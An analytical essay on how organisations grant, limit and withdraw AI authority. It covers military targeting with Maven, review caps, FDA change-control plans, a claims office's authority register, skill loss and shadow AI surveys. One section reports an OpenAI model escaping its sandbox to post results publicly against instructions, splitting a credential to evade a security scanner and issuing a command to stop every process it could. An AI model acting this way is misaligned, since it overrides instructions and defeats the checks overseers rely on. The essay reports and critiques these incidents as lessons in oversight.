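*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ten months before the strike, recommends that commanders specify when, where and in what circumstances staff may use an AI system, and be able to withdraw it when conditions change. It warns that AI tends to fail in settings unlike those it was trained on. Staff are also tempted to use a flexible chatbot for jobs that nobody has tested it on.

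They want operators to learn what a system can't do, and they want those involved in lethal operations to pass an exam. Each unit would need regular recertification and a responsible-AI officer to record software faults and users' mistakes, much as the armed services already record accidents.

The training recommendation applies directly to Minab, since an operator who knew Maven's limits would have known whether it checked for stale information. The case for incident records is less simple, because the analyst's 2019 note was a record, but in the wrong system. A responsible-AI officer could likewise write excellent reports that never reach the people choosing targets. Probasco and colleagues offer no trial showing how much their measures reduce errors, so a military that adopts them should test whether a recorded fault changes the next decision.

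### Why reliability is a weaker guide to plans

Probasco and colleagues would scrutinise predictions about people more closely than predictions that follow from physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, makes a related argument about when a good test record justifies trust.

If an AI classifies a vehicle as a tank, somebody can in principle check whether it is one. The army can repeat this for thousands of vehicles, count the errors and retrain the model. It can't test battle plans this way, because a sound plan may fail through bad luck and a poor one may succeed because the enemy made a worse mistake. Even after the battle, officers may disagree about whether the AI gave good advice.

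Pfaff uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. An enemy tank's current location is a puzzle, while its commander's intentions for next week are closer to a mystery.

Pfaff would therefore judge the people and software together by how well they fit their surroundings. Staff would ask whether the system presents the relevant facts clearly, whether its explanations are plausible, and whether people revise those explanations as events unfold. These questions are sensible, but two commanders could answer them differently, and Pfaff gives no score at which a system becomes fit to use. The argument is more useful as a warning that success at recognising tanks doesn't justify giving a system authority to plan an attack on them.

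Even so, staff can test parts of a plan. In a July 2025 wargame at the Army War College, a team asked Donovan, an AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the plan didn't account for limits on resources, and the team took 30 minutes to notice. One player still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and newer models might not make the same mistake. But somebody could have compared the plan with the available resources before the game depended on it, without having to predict the enemy.

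### Setting the rules before the event

When a decision is too urgent for people to judge at the time, they may have had months to consider similar cases in advance. The US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a gun that defends a ship at short range, has a setting that lets it fire by itself. Crews enable this setting only under strict conditions and follow a well-known protocol, as Probasco and colleagues note, so people exercise much of their judgement before a missile appears.

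This works best when sensors can measure the features that matter, such as speed and course, and few harmless objects share them. It works less well when the rule depends on people's intentions. A computer can calculate whether an object will hit the ship, but not whether the people in an approaching car are hostile.

The claims office could use the same method on the night of a storm. Suppose 200 customers report at ten o'clock that their homes are uninhabitable, and no handler is available until morning. A rule written in advance lets the AI pay up to £150 for one night in a hotel if the customer has an active policy and lives in the storm area. The AI isn't allowed to refuse anyone, so claims that don't meet the conditions go to a manager on call. If 20 of the 200 customers were not entitled to the money, the office loses at most £3,000, and the other 180 have somewhere to sleep.

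The rule is safe largely because its errors cost the office money rather than leaving a customer outside. A rule that let the AI refuse emergency help overnight would be just as quick but far more dangerous.

Rules made in advance can also become outdated. The Minab school's classification as a military site was an earlier judgement that nobody had revised. A military could automatically remove a site from its target list unless somebody has examined new images of it within, say, the past 30 days. These checks would take analysts' time in quiet periods, when they have time to spare.

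The captains at Fort Polk advise units to write their limits into standing procedures before they come under operational pressure. A staff that waits until an attack is hours away will have strong reasons to decide that it can skip a particular check.

### Limiting the AI to narrow actions

Some weapons can act alone only in defence, which seems a natural boundary. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that air defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically since the 1980s, once operators switch that function on. The people these systems protect may die if the response is delayed.

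But "defensive" can cover almost anything near friendly troops. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that people watching the operation had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press.

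The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi's account of the AI's role comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and Barakat told his story to the American broadcaster NPR. The soldiers were about 300 metres away, so the commander may have believed that waiting would endanger them. The software may have correctly identified a vehicle, but that didn't establish who was inside.

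A useful permission therefore has to be narrower than "protect the force". It might allow a gun to destroy missiles on course for one ship, within a set distance, until the captain switches it off. The system could trigger a reversible response, such as moving people into shelter, on weaker evidence than it would need to fire.

According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover systems that analyse intelligence or recommend targets. The directive applies to a ship's automatic gun but not to software that puts a school on a target list.

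### Giving each reviewer fewer recommendations

Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which draws on Manson's reporting. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept".

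If checking a target properly takes 30 minutes, checking 5,000 targets takes 2,500 hours, or about 313 people each working one eight-hour shift. At 20 seconds per target, four people could finish in one shift. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* cites reports that some targeting decisions in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds, only long enough to confirm that the person was male.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made a larger claim about productivity. In an interview that Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) replayed, he said that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, while one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Even working 12 hours every day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other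 people may have reviewed the targets later. His figures still show how easily planners could produce targets faster than people can review them.

If each check takes half an hour, a cap would limit each reviewer to 16 targets in an eight-hour shift. The commander would then have to provide more reviewers, accept a shorter list or start earlier. Before the Minab strike, the Pentagon had cut the number of people who could do such checks. According to the Los Angeles Times, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and the team at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, shrank from ten people to one. At this pace, one person would need more than 60 working days to check 1,000 sites. The original team of ten would have needed more than six days, so even they would have had to start early or concentrate on sites near homes,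 schools and hospitals.

The officials said that nobody from the civilian-harm team had reviewed the Minab site, and that it was unclear whether a review would have prevented the strike. A cap gives people time to look, but it does little good if they look only at the same outdated record. A cap is also unsuitable when a missile is seconds from hitting a ship.

### Slowing the process down

Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organisation, asks whether a faster tempo is always necessary. It quotes the researcher Zena Assaad, who suggests that militaries may be responding to a "fabricated fear of falling behind". Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, gives the opposing view, that whoever observes and decides fastest has an advantage in war.

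Some strikes are urgent, while others can wait for more checks. An enemy may move a missile launcher within the hour, so an army that spends two hours checking it will often find it gone. A naval headquarters will still be there tomorrow. A commander can slow down only the strikes on fixed sites near civilians, and accept that some military targets will survive the first day. This gives up some surprise, and the people planning the operation may know of drawbacks that outsiders don't.

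AI can also make a slower decision possible. The brigade at Fort Polk used AI to draft its orders quickly and spent the time it saved thinking about the plan. Before the attack on Iran, however, planners seem to have used at least some of the time Maven saved to get through a very long list.

### Should AI ever have final authority over irreversible harm?

Zafar proposes that AI should never have final authority over decisions that can cause death, permanent disability, indefinite loss of liberty or irreversible ecological damage. The reason is moral and doesn't depend on AI making more mistakes than people. Zafar holds that an AI system, unlike a person, can't bear responsibility, face punishment or try to make amends to those it has harmed.

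Whether Zafar's rule permits a ship's automatic gun depends on who or what has final authority over it. If the captain has final authority because he or she switches the gun on, the rule permits the gun. But it would also seem to permit a commander to switch on a system that chooses its own targets across a city for a month. If final authority belongs to whatever selects the target at the last moment, the rule forbids the gun, and the crew may die because nobody could react in time. A workable ban would have to specify how closely the person's decision must be tied to each use of force, including the type of target, the area and the length of time.

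A ban may also do little where people already give the final approval. Defence Secretary Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" about killing (Lyngaas). No published account suggests that Maven launched the missiles at Minab by itself, so the strike would probably have complied with Zafar's rule. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

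Opponents of a ban can reply that people make terrible mistakes under the same pressure. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and an American airstrike hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. In August 2021 American forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. These cases make it hard to argue that leaving the decision to people is safe, but they don't show that AI would have decided better.

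Finding out whether AI reduces wrong strikes would require comparing similar strikes with and without it, and militaries keep most of the necessary information secret. Shabibi's analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm. Even if AI improves accuracy, the number of wrong strikes might not fall if the military also attacks more targets. For example, if the error rate fell from 2 to 1 per cent while the number of targets rose from 200 to 1,000, wrong strikes would increase from four to ten.

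Zafar accepts part of the reply and argues that human decisions need limits too, because unstructured judgement is hard to audit and experience loses its value when conditions change quickly. The moral case for keeping people in charge also depends on someone actually holding them responsible. More than six months after the Minab strike, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for it. A provision in the House of Representatives' draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report on the strike within 30 days of completing it.

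## Raising, lowering and withdrawing authority over time

A permission can go out of date. The claims office lets its AI pay small claims because of evidence from particular claims, one version of the software and one group of handlers, and all three will change.

The cases an AI handles can change while its software stays the same. Engineers call this drift. In an earlier example, the AI was unsure about 400 of the day's 2,000 claims and made most of its errors on them. If a bad winter makes it unsure about 1,000 of the 2,000, its overall error rate rises from 2 to 4.25 per cent. Fraudsters can also cause drift by copying claims that the AI has already paid.

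The supplier may also replace the model, and staff adapt to the tool. A handler who checked every invoice in January may only skim them by June, after months of finding few errors. New colleagues may never have decided a claim without the AI.

The office should therefore give each permission an end date, after which the AI drops one authority level unless somebody renews it. A lapse sends 1,600 payments to the manager's staff for review, which is harder for a busy manager to ignore than a reminder. Because a lapse creates this extra work, the office should avoid end dates in the storm season and name a deputy who can renew the permission if the manager is away.

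### What survives a model update

If the supplier replaces the model overnight, the office doesn't have to start again from nothing.

| Evidence | Can the office still use it? |
|---|---|
| Harm done by each kind of error, and how often the office recovers its money | Yes, because this depends on customers and banks |
| Accuracy of handlers working without the AI | Yes, if it is recent |
| Tests of caps, delays and backups | Yes, if the update left those connections alone |
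| The AI's error rate and the reliability of its confidence scores | No |
| A clean record on rare, serious errors | No, the count starts again |
| Results of attempts to defraud the system | No, a new model may have new weaknesses |
| Share of errors that reviewers miss | Only as a rough guide, because the new errors may look different |

The office can collect some of the missing evidence quickly. Experienced handlers have already re-examined 1,000 payments for the promotion gate, so staff can run the new version on the same claims and compare its answers with the handlers'. Suppose the old and new versions each get 50 claims wrong, but only 30 of those claims are the same. The error rate hasn't changed, but the new version makes 20 mistakes that the old one didn't, and handlers who have learned to spot the old mistakes may miss them.

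The old version approved all 1,000 claims, so they can't show whether the new version would pay claims that the old one refused. The office also needs a set of verified refusals and fraud referrals. It should look at serious errors separately, since an update can improve overall results but leave serious errors unchanged, as happened with interval cancers under the newer mammography model.

The gate for small payments requires 30 working days with no change to the software, so the AI will never pass if the supplier updates the model every month. The office could refuse updates and miss security fixes, or install them without restarting the count and rely on evidence about software it no longer uses. It would do better to agree in advance which changes the supplier may make and which tests each change must pass.

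### Approving changes in advance

American law already allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, changes consistent with it need no new application.

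The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains the three parts of a plan for changing a device that uses AI. The first part lists the specific changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the updated model must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

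In the FDA's example, an imaging system highlights possible cancers, and its plan allows retraining to make it faster as long as its accuracy stays above a fixed level. Retraining makes the model 20 per cent faster and leaves it as accurate as before, so the manufacturer can release the update and only has to record what it did. The manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't cover this change, which could affect safety, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

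The U.S. Code also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A manufacturer therefore can't get an unsafe or ineffective device approved by promising to improve it later.

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each changed version with the original. Comparing each version only with the previous one lets small losses add up. Suppose the claims office accepts any monthly update that raises the error rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points over the previous version. After twelve updates, the rate could have risen from 5 to 8.6 per cent, although every update passed.

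The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says that a change outside the plan, or one that fails its tests, needs a new submission. The FDA is a little less strict, saying that the manufacturer must check whether a new submission is needed and that it usually will be. The August 2025 version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, keeps the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers don't have to use a plan.

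The claims office could write a much shorter plan. The supplier may retrain the model on new invoices if the retrained model makes no more than 50 errors on the 1,000 verified payments, sends no payment to the wrong person, and handles only 5 per cent of claims in its first week. A model from another supplier or a new type of policy would fall outside the plan and return the AI to full review. The contract should require the supplier to announce every update, since the office can't test a change it doesn't know about. The plan also doesn't address drift, which comes from unplanned changes such as a bad winter.

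### A register entry for small payments

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI, proposes a register of everything a team has delegated. Each entry records the level of autonomy, the reason for it and the results so far. The framework also calls for a named person to be accountable for everything the AI produces, because if only a "process" is responsible, nobody has enough reason to keep checking carefully.

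Once small payments have passed their gate, the claims office's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Pay claims of up to £500 into a bank account already listed on the policy |
| Authority level | Acts and is checked by sample |
| Limits | At most 1,800 payments a day; money leaves at five o'clock |
| Evidence | 30 working days on one software version; 50 errors in 1,000 verified payments, averaging £30; none to the wrong person |
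| Changes approved in advance | Retraining on new invoices, if the new version passes the agreed tests |
| Owner | Head of claims, with a named deputy |
| Review date | Six months from approval; returns to full review if nobody renews it |
| Demotion triggers | 27 or more errors in a week's 350 checks; any payment to the wrong person; a software change outside the plan |
| Who can lower the level | Any handler, or anyone who deals with complaints |

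Handlers check a sample of 70 of the 1,600 small payments each day, or 350 a week. At the usual error rate of 5 per cent, they will find an average of 17.5 errors a week.

The trigger is set at 27 errors rather than 24 to limit false alarms. The promotion gate requires errors to cost less than £2 a payment on average, and at £30 an error, the sample stops meeting that requirement at 24 errors. But even if the AI is no worse than before, 24 or more errors will occur by chance in 7.5 per cent of weeks, which would mean about four false alarms a year. With the trigger at 27, the false-alarm rate is 1.8 per cent a week, or about one a year.

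Bara would lower the AI's authority immediately after a critical error, but would wait for a high error rate to last two planning cycles in a row before doing so. The table shows how long each rule takes on average to lower the AI's authority.

| Rule | Error rate still 5% (false alarm) | Rate rises to 7% | Rate rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 or more errors in a week | 13 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
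| 27 or more errors in a week | 55 weeks | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| 27 or more errors, two weeks running | About 60 years | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |

Waiting for a second bad week almost eliminates false alarms, but a moderate rise in errors could then continue for three months.

These figures assume that handlers find every error in the sample. If they missed half, an error rate of 10 per cent would look like 5 per cent, and the office would take about a year to react. The office should plant errors in the sample too, and set the trigger according to how many of them its handlers find.

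A false alarm needn't cost much. Full review adds 1,530 checks a day, at a cost of £3,060. If the AI had to repeat its 30 days of testing, the extra checks would cost £91,800, and the manager would have good reason to ignore the next alarm. But one day of full review covers 1,600 payments, which is enough to show whether the error rate has doubled. Handlers would find about 80 errors if nothing had changed and about 160 if the rate had doubled. The office could restore the AI's authority after two normal days if the software hasn't changed and the errors behind the alarm have no common cause. It should write this rule into the register before the first alarm, when nobody is impatient to get back to normal.

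### Slow promotion and easy demotion

Bara deliberately makes authority harder to raise than to lower. An AI must complete at least three planning cycles at the lowest of his four levels before moving up, then five at the second and eight at the third. With the two-week cycles in his example, an AI would need at least 32 weeks to reach the top level. Any team member can lower the level immediately, without formal approval.

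Bara does this because organisations under pressure to produce more will keep delegating more. The salaries of the claims office's 21 reviewers appear in its budget, but the errors they prevent don't. After six good months, somebody will ask why the office still needs them all. If it cuts some of them, lowering the AI's authority later would mean hiring people and admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. He wants demotion to be routine and free of stigma, so that managers don't put it off to protect their reputations.

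The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite difficulty, which they see as doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents holding back their use. Better evidence of reliability would therefore help organisations adopt agents as well as make them safer. Their ten principles for managing agents include testing before deployment, assurance during operation, the ability to interrupt them, and human oversight.

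The two concerns probably apply at different times. Before an office has used an AI, doubt about its reliability limits how much authority the office gives it, and a good test record is a sound reason to give it more. Once the AI has worked well for a year, people can cite the same record as a reason to cut the checks that would reveal a decline. An office that gives an AI more authority on evidence that it is reliable therefore also needs an easy way to reduce that authority.

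If anyone can lower the AI system's level of authority, a handler who fears for her job could do it every week. The office can ask for a written reason and review it within a day, keeping the lower level in place until the review is done.

Bara would also lower an AI's authority when there are too few people to check its work. This works badly if the lower level needs more checking, as it does for small payments. If half of the office's reviewers are ill, switching from checking a sample to checking every claim will only lengthen the queue. The office should give the AI fewer claims instead and let some customers wait.

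Bara's numbers are his own estimates, and he hasn't tested the framework in a real organisation. He concedes that companies that reward speed over accuracy will bypass it. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that AI developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods but need stronger incentives to use them.

### How OpenAI withdrew and restored access

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew one of its models from internal use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring when it started behaving in ways that the pre-deployment tests hadn't revealed.

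In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published its results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

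In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential to reach other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole credential was never visible to the scanner. It stated openly that this was to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long jobs, and trained this model to do better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue.

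Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

This is a good example of how to withdraw authority, because OpenAI fixed specific faults, tested the fixes on the cases that had gone wrong and restored only limited access. The evidence that the fixes worked is weaker, because OpenAI gives no figures and graded the missed actions itself. One of those actions was a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine it was using, and it did no damage only because it timed out. A replay also tests only known failures, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not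 behave the same way each time.

The pause couldn't undo everything either. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

### Whether people can still do the work

OpenAI could withdraw its model fairly easily because only a limited group was using it. The claims office relies on its AI every day, so the manager may feel unable to switch it off even if she has full authority to do so. Suppose a handler needs an average of ten minutes to decide a claim without the AI. Deciding 2,000 claims a day would take 333 hours, which requires about 42 handlers. With 21 handlers, the office would fall behind by about 1,000 claims a day, and after two weeks some 10,000 customers would be waiting.

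The remaining handlers must also be good at the job. The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help spot growths. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

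Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower.

This was an observational study, so it can't show that AI caused the fall. The patients in the second period may have had fewer growths to find. Each period also lasted only three months, so seasonal differences could have affected the result.

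A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
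|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. In the adjusted results, neither group was clearly better or worse after having AI than before.

The two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI has gone. If so, a claims office's handlers would be at their weakest in the first weeks after it withdrew its AI, when it most needed them. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

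The Norwegian trial can't rule out a real loss. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors estimated the size of polyps by eye. They also all went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary changes over time could have hidden an effect.

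Neither study involved office work, but regular practice is a precaution that takes little time. Bara wants teams to do some of their delegated work without AI at set intervals. If each of the 21 handlers spent four hours every two weeks deciding claims unaided, they would decide about 500 of the 20,000 claims that arrive in that time. The office could compare these decisions with the AI's and would notice if handlers were becoming slower or less accurate.

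The office doesn't need to preserve all of its handlers' skills equally. If the AI for small payments failed, the office could pay every claim under £100 for a week and accept some losses. It has no such fallback for refusals and fraud referrals, so handlers should spend most of their practice time on those.

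## How tight restrictions lead staff to unapproved tools

The office can learn from its practice sessions only if handlers decide those claims unaided. But a handler can photograph a claim form with her phone and ask a public chatbot whether it looks fraudulent. Unapproved tools, or shadow AI, are AI tools that staff use for work without their employer's permission. Some opponents of tight restrictions argue that the restrictions make shadow AI more common and so reduce the employer's control.

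### How a ban can produce hidden use

Suppose the office forbids every AI tool except the claims system, which can't summarise long documents. A handler must read a 40-page surveyor's report and decide the claim by five o'clock. She could ask for a summarising tool, but the IT department takes six weeks to answer. She pastes the report into the free chatbot she already uses at home and has a summary within a minute. She finishes on time and tells nobody, because she would have to admit breaking the rule.

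None of the office's limits applies to this chatbot. It has no authority level, and the daily cap doesn't count the claims it influences. A reviewer would take its reasoning for the handler's own. If the chatbot misreads flood exclusions, staff can't find the affected claims by searching the records, which they could do after a faulty update to the approved system. Another company also now holds the surveyor's report, which includes the customer's name and address.

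Requiring staff to approve the AI's recommendations can create the same pressure, even without a ban. A handler with 58 seconds per claim might paste each one into a chatbot and ask whether the AI's recommendation is right. The office would believe a person was checking the AI when another AI was doing most of the checking. Planted errors wouldn't expose this, because the office would credit the handler with every error the chatbot caught.

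*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) draws on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that prohibited generative AI. Some used it secretly, and three described using it on a personal laptop to protect themselves. One weighed hiding their AI use and keeping the job against giving up AI and working more slowly. Another, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had ignored their AI use when it seemed responsible.

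These interviews show that tight restrictions can lead staff to unapproved tools, but not how often this happens. The participants may have had more to lose from a ban than most office workers, because AI helped them with tasks that their other software made slow.

### What the surveys measure

Most of the figures on unapproved tools come from companies that sell a remedy. BlackFog, which sells software to stop data leaving a company, commissioned a survey of 2,000 employees at British and American companies with more than 500 staff. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), 49 per cent said they used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. 63 per cent thought it acceptable to use AI without the IT department's oversight if their company offered no approved option.

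PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations, commissioned a survey of 1,250 office professionals who worked outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, reports that 66 per cent had used AI at work while believing that company policy didn't permit it. Janke gives the 66 per cent first as a share of all the office professionals and later as a share of those who had used AI. If a fifth of the sample had never used AI, 66 per cent of users would be 53 per cent of the whole sample.

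The largest of the three surveys produced the lowest figure. 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) reports that 27 per cent of 5,200 desk-based workers had used AI applications that their company hadn't bought or approved. 1Password sells tools for controlling access to company systems. Some reports give 25 per cent instead, which is the figure 1Password (2025) published for the 1,500 people it surveyed in North America.

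| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees in two countries | Using AI tools that the employer hasn't approved | 49% |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office professionals in four countries | Having used AI at work while believing it was against policy | 66% |
| 1Password | 5,200 desk workers in six countries, including 1,901 in IT and security | Having used AI applications that the company didn't buy or approve | 27% |

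Differences between the questions partly explain the gap. PagerDuty's figure includes somebody who broke a rule once, two years ago, but not somebody who uses a personal chatbot every day and wrongly believes her employer allows it. All three surveys also depend on people admitting to something that could get them into trouble, which would make the figures too low. The sponsors gain from high figures, but this doesn't prove that any of them distorted the results.

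Larger surveys have similar problems. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44 per cent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing that they used it. The 44 per cent may include people who used only approved tools, since an employee can break a policy by pasting forbidden data into one. In a 2024 study of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78 per cent of AI users brought their own tools to work, but some of their employers may not have objected.

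These are mostly surveys of office workers, so the rate in a hospital or government department may differ. A nurse on a busy ward may have less time to type into a chatbot than a claims handler, but a single message could reveal a patient's diagnosis. Some civil servants work on computers with no internet connection, while others answer letters from the public on ordinary laptops.

### How a Verizon figure changed its meaning

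Security data from company devices can avoid some of the problems with asking people. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, 45 per cent of employees regularly use AI on their corporate devices, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. The figure includes authorised and unauthorised use.

The summary at the top of Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), nevertheless presents the figure as a tripling in the use of unapproved "shadow AI". Further down, the release correctly describes the figure as frequent use of AI tools. Verdict, a business news site, reported that the share of employees using shadow AI had risen from 15 to 45 per cent.

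*49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned*, published on a personal website, originally made the same mistake. According to its correction, Verizon had tracked how often people used AI without asking whether their employer had approved the tool. The corrected version replaces Verizon's figure with BlackFog's 49 per cent. The two figures are so close that a reader could easily take one as confirmation of the other.

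The mistake matters because regular use can triple while unapproved use falls. If a company gives all its staff a licensed assistant, many more of them will use AI every week, and some will stop using the free chatbot they relied on before.

Verizon has evidence that a good deal of AI use is hidden from employers. It found that 67 per cent of users reached AI services on corporate devices through non-corporate accounts, slightly fewer than the year before. Employers usually can't see what staff type into personal accounts, though some allow staff to use them. In Verizon's data from software that detects sensitive files leaving a company, shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious action by insiders, and its share had quadrupled. Staff most often uploaded source code.

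Evidence on the cost is weaker. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 IBM study in which one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of shadow AI. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of it. But a company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to install security updates, so the unapproved tools may not account for all of the difference.

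### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban about four weeks later. Economists used the ban as a natural experiment, comparing the software developers it affected with similar developers elsewhere. They measured how much work the developers did from public GitHub records.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT. This figure comes from one measure, the chance that a developer published a new release of a program on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 per cent. The drop appeared only among developers who had listed an organisation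 on their profile, and broader measures of output showed no statistically significant change.

A year later, the economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which has very different results. They studied more than 36,000 developers in four countries, comparing the four working days before the ban with four afterwards. They found no significant effect on the overall quantity or quality of output, although Italian developers resolved fewer reported problems.

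Less experienced developers did more work without ChatGPT. In the first two working days, they were about 10 per cent more likely to record any output, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes over the four days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing these developers down, but can't rule out that it had been a distraction.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent, and that novices had gained the most productivity from it. The other study's window of a few days may be too short to detect an effect on projects that take weeks. Both teams measured GitHub activity, which is only a rough guide to useful work.

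#### How people got around the ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were getting around the ban. The easiest way to do so was with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google search interest in VPNs in Italy was 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the economists estimated it would have been without the ban. Over the week it averaged about 21 points higher.

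They found a smaller change in the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of Italians using its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by nearly a tenth over the week, but ordinary Tor use barely changed.

Many people therefore looked for a way around the ban, and some probably found one. But the ban seems to have stopped others. Productivity fell by 6.4 per cent, which would be hard to explain if almost every developer had regained access within days. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether VPNs or other AI tools could have distorted their results, and concluded that any effect was probably small.

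#### What the ban can't show about employers

We can't estimate from the study what share of staff would break an employer's ban. The searches and Tor connections came from the whole country, and Kreitmeir and Raschky couldn't link them to particular developers or tell whether anyone wanted ChatGPT for work. Italians who used a VPN were also getting around a block that the state had placed on a company, whereas an employee who uses one to get around an employer's ban may lose her job.

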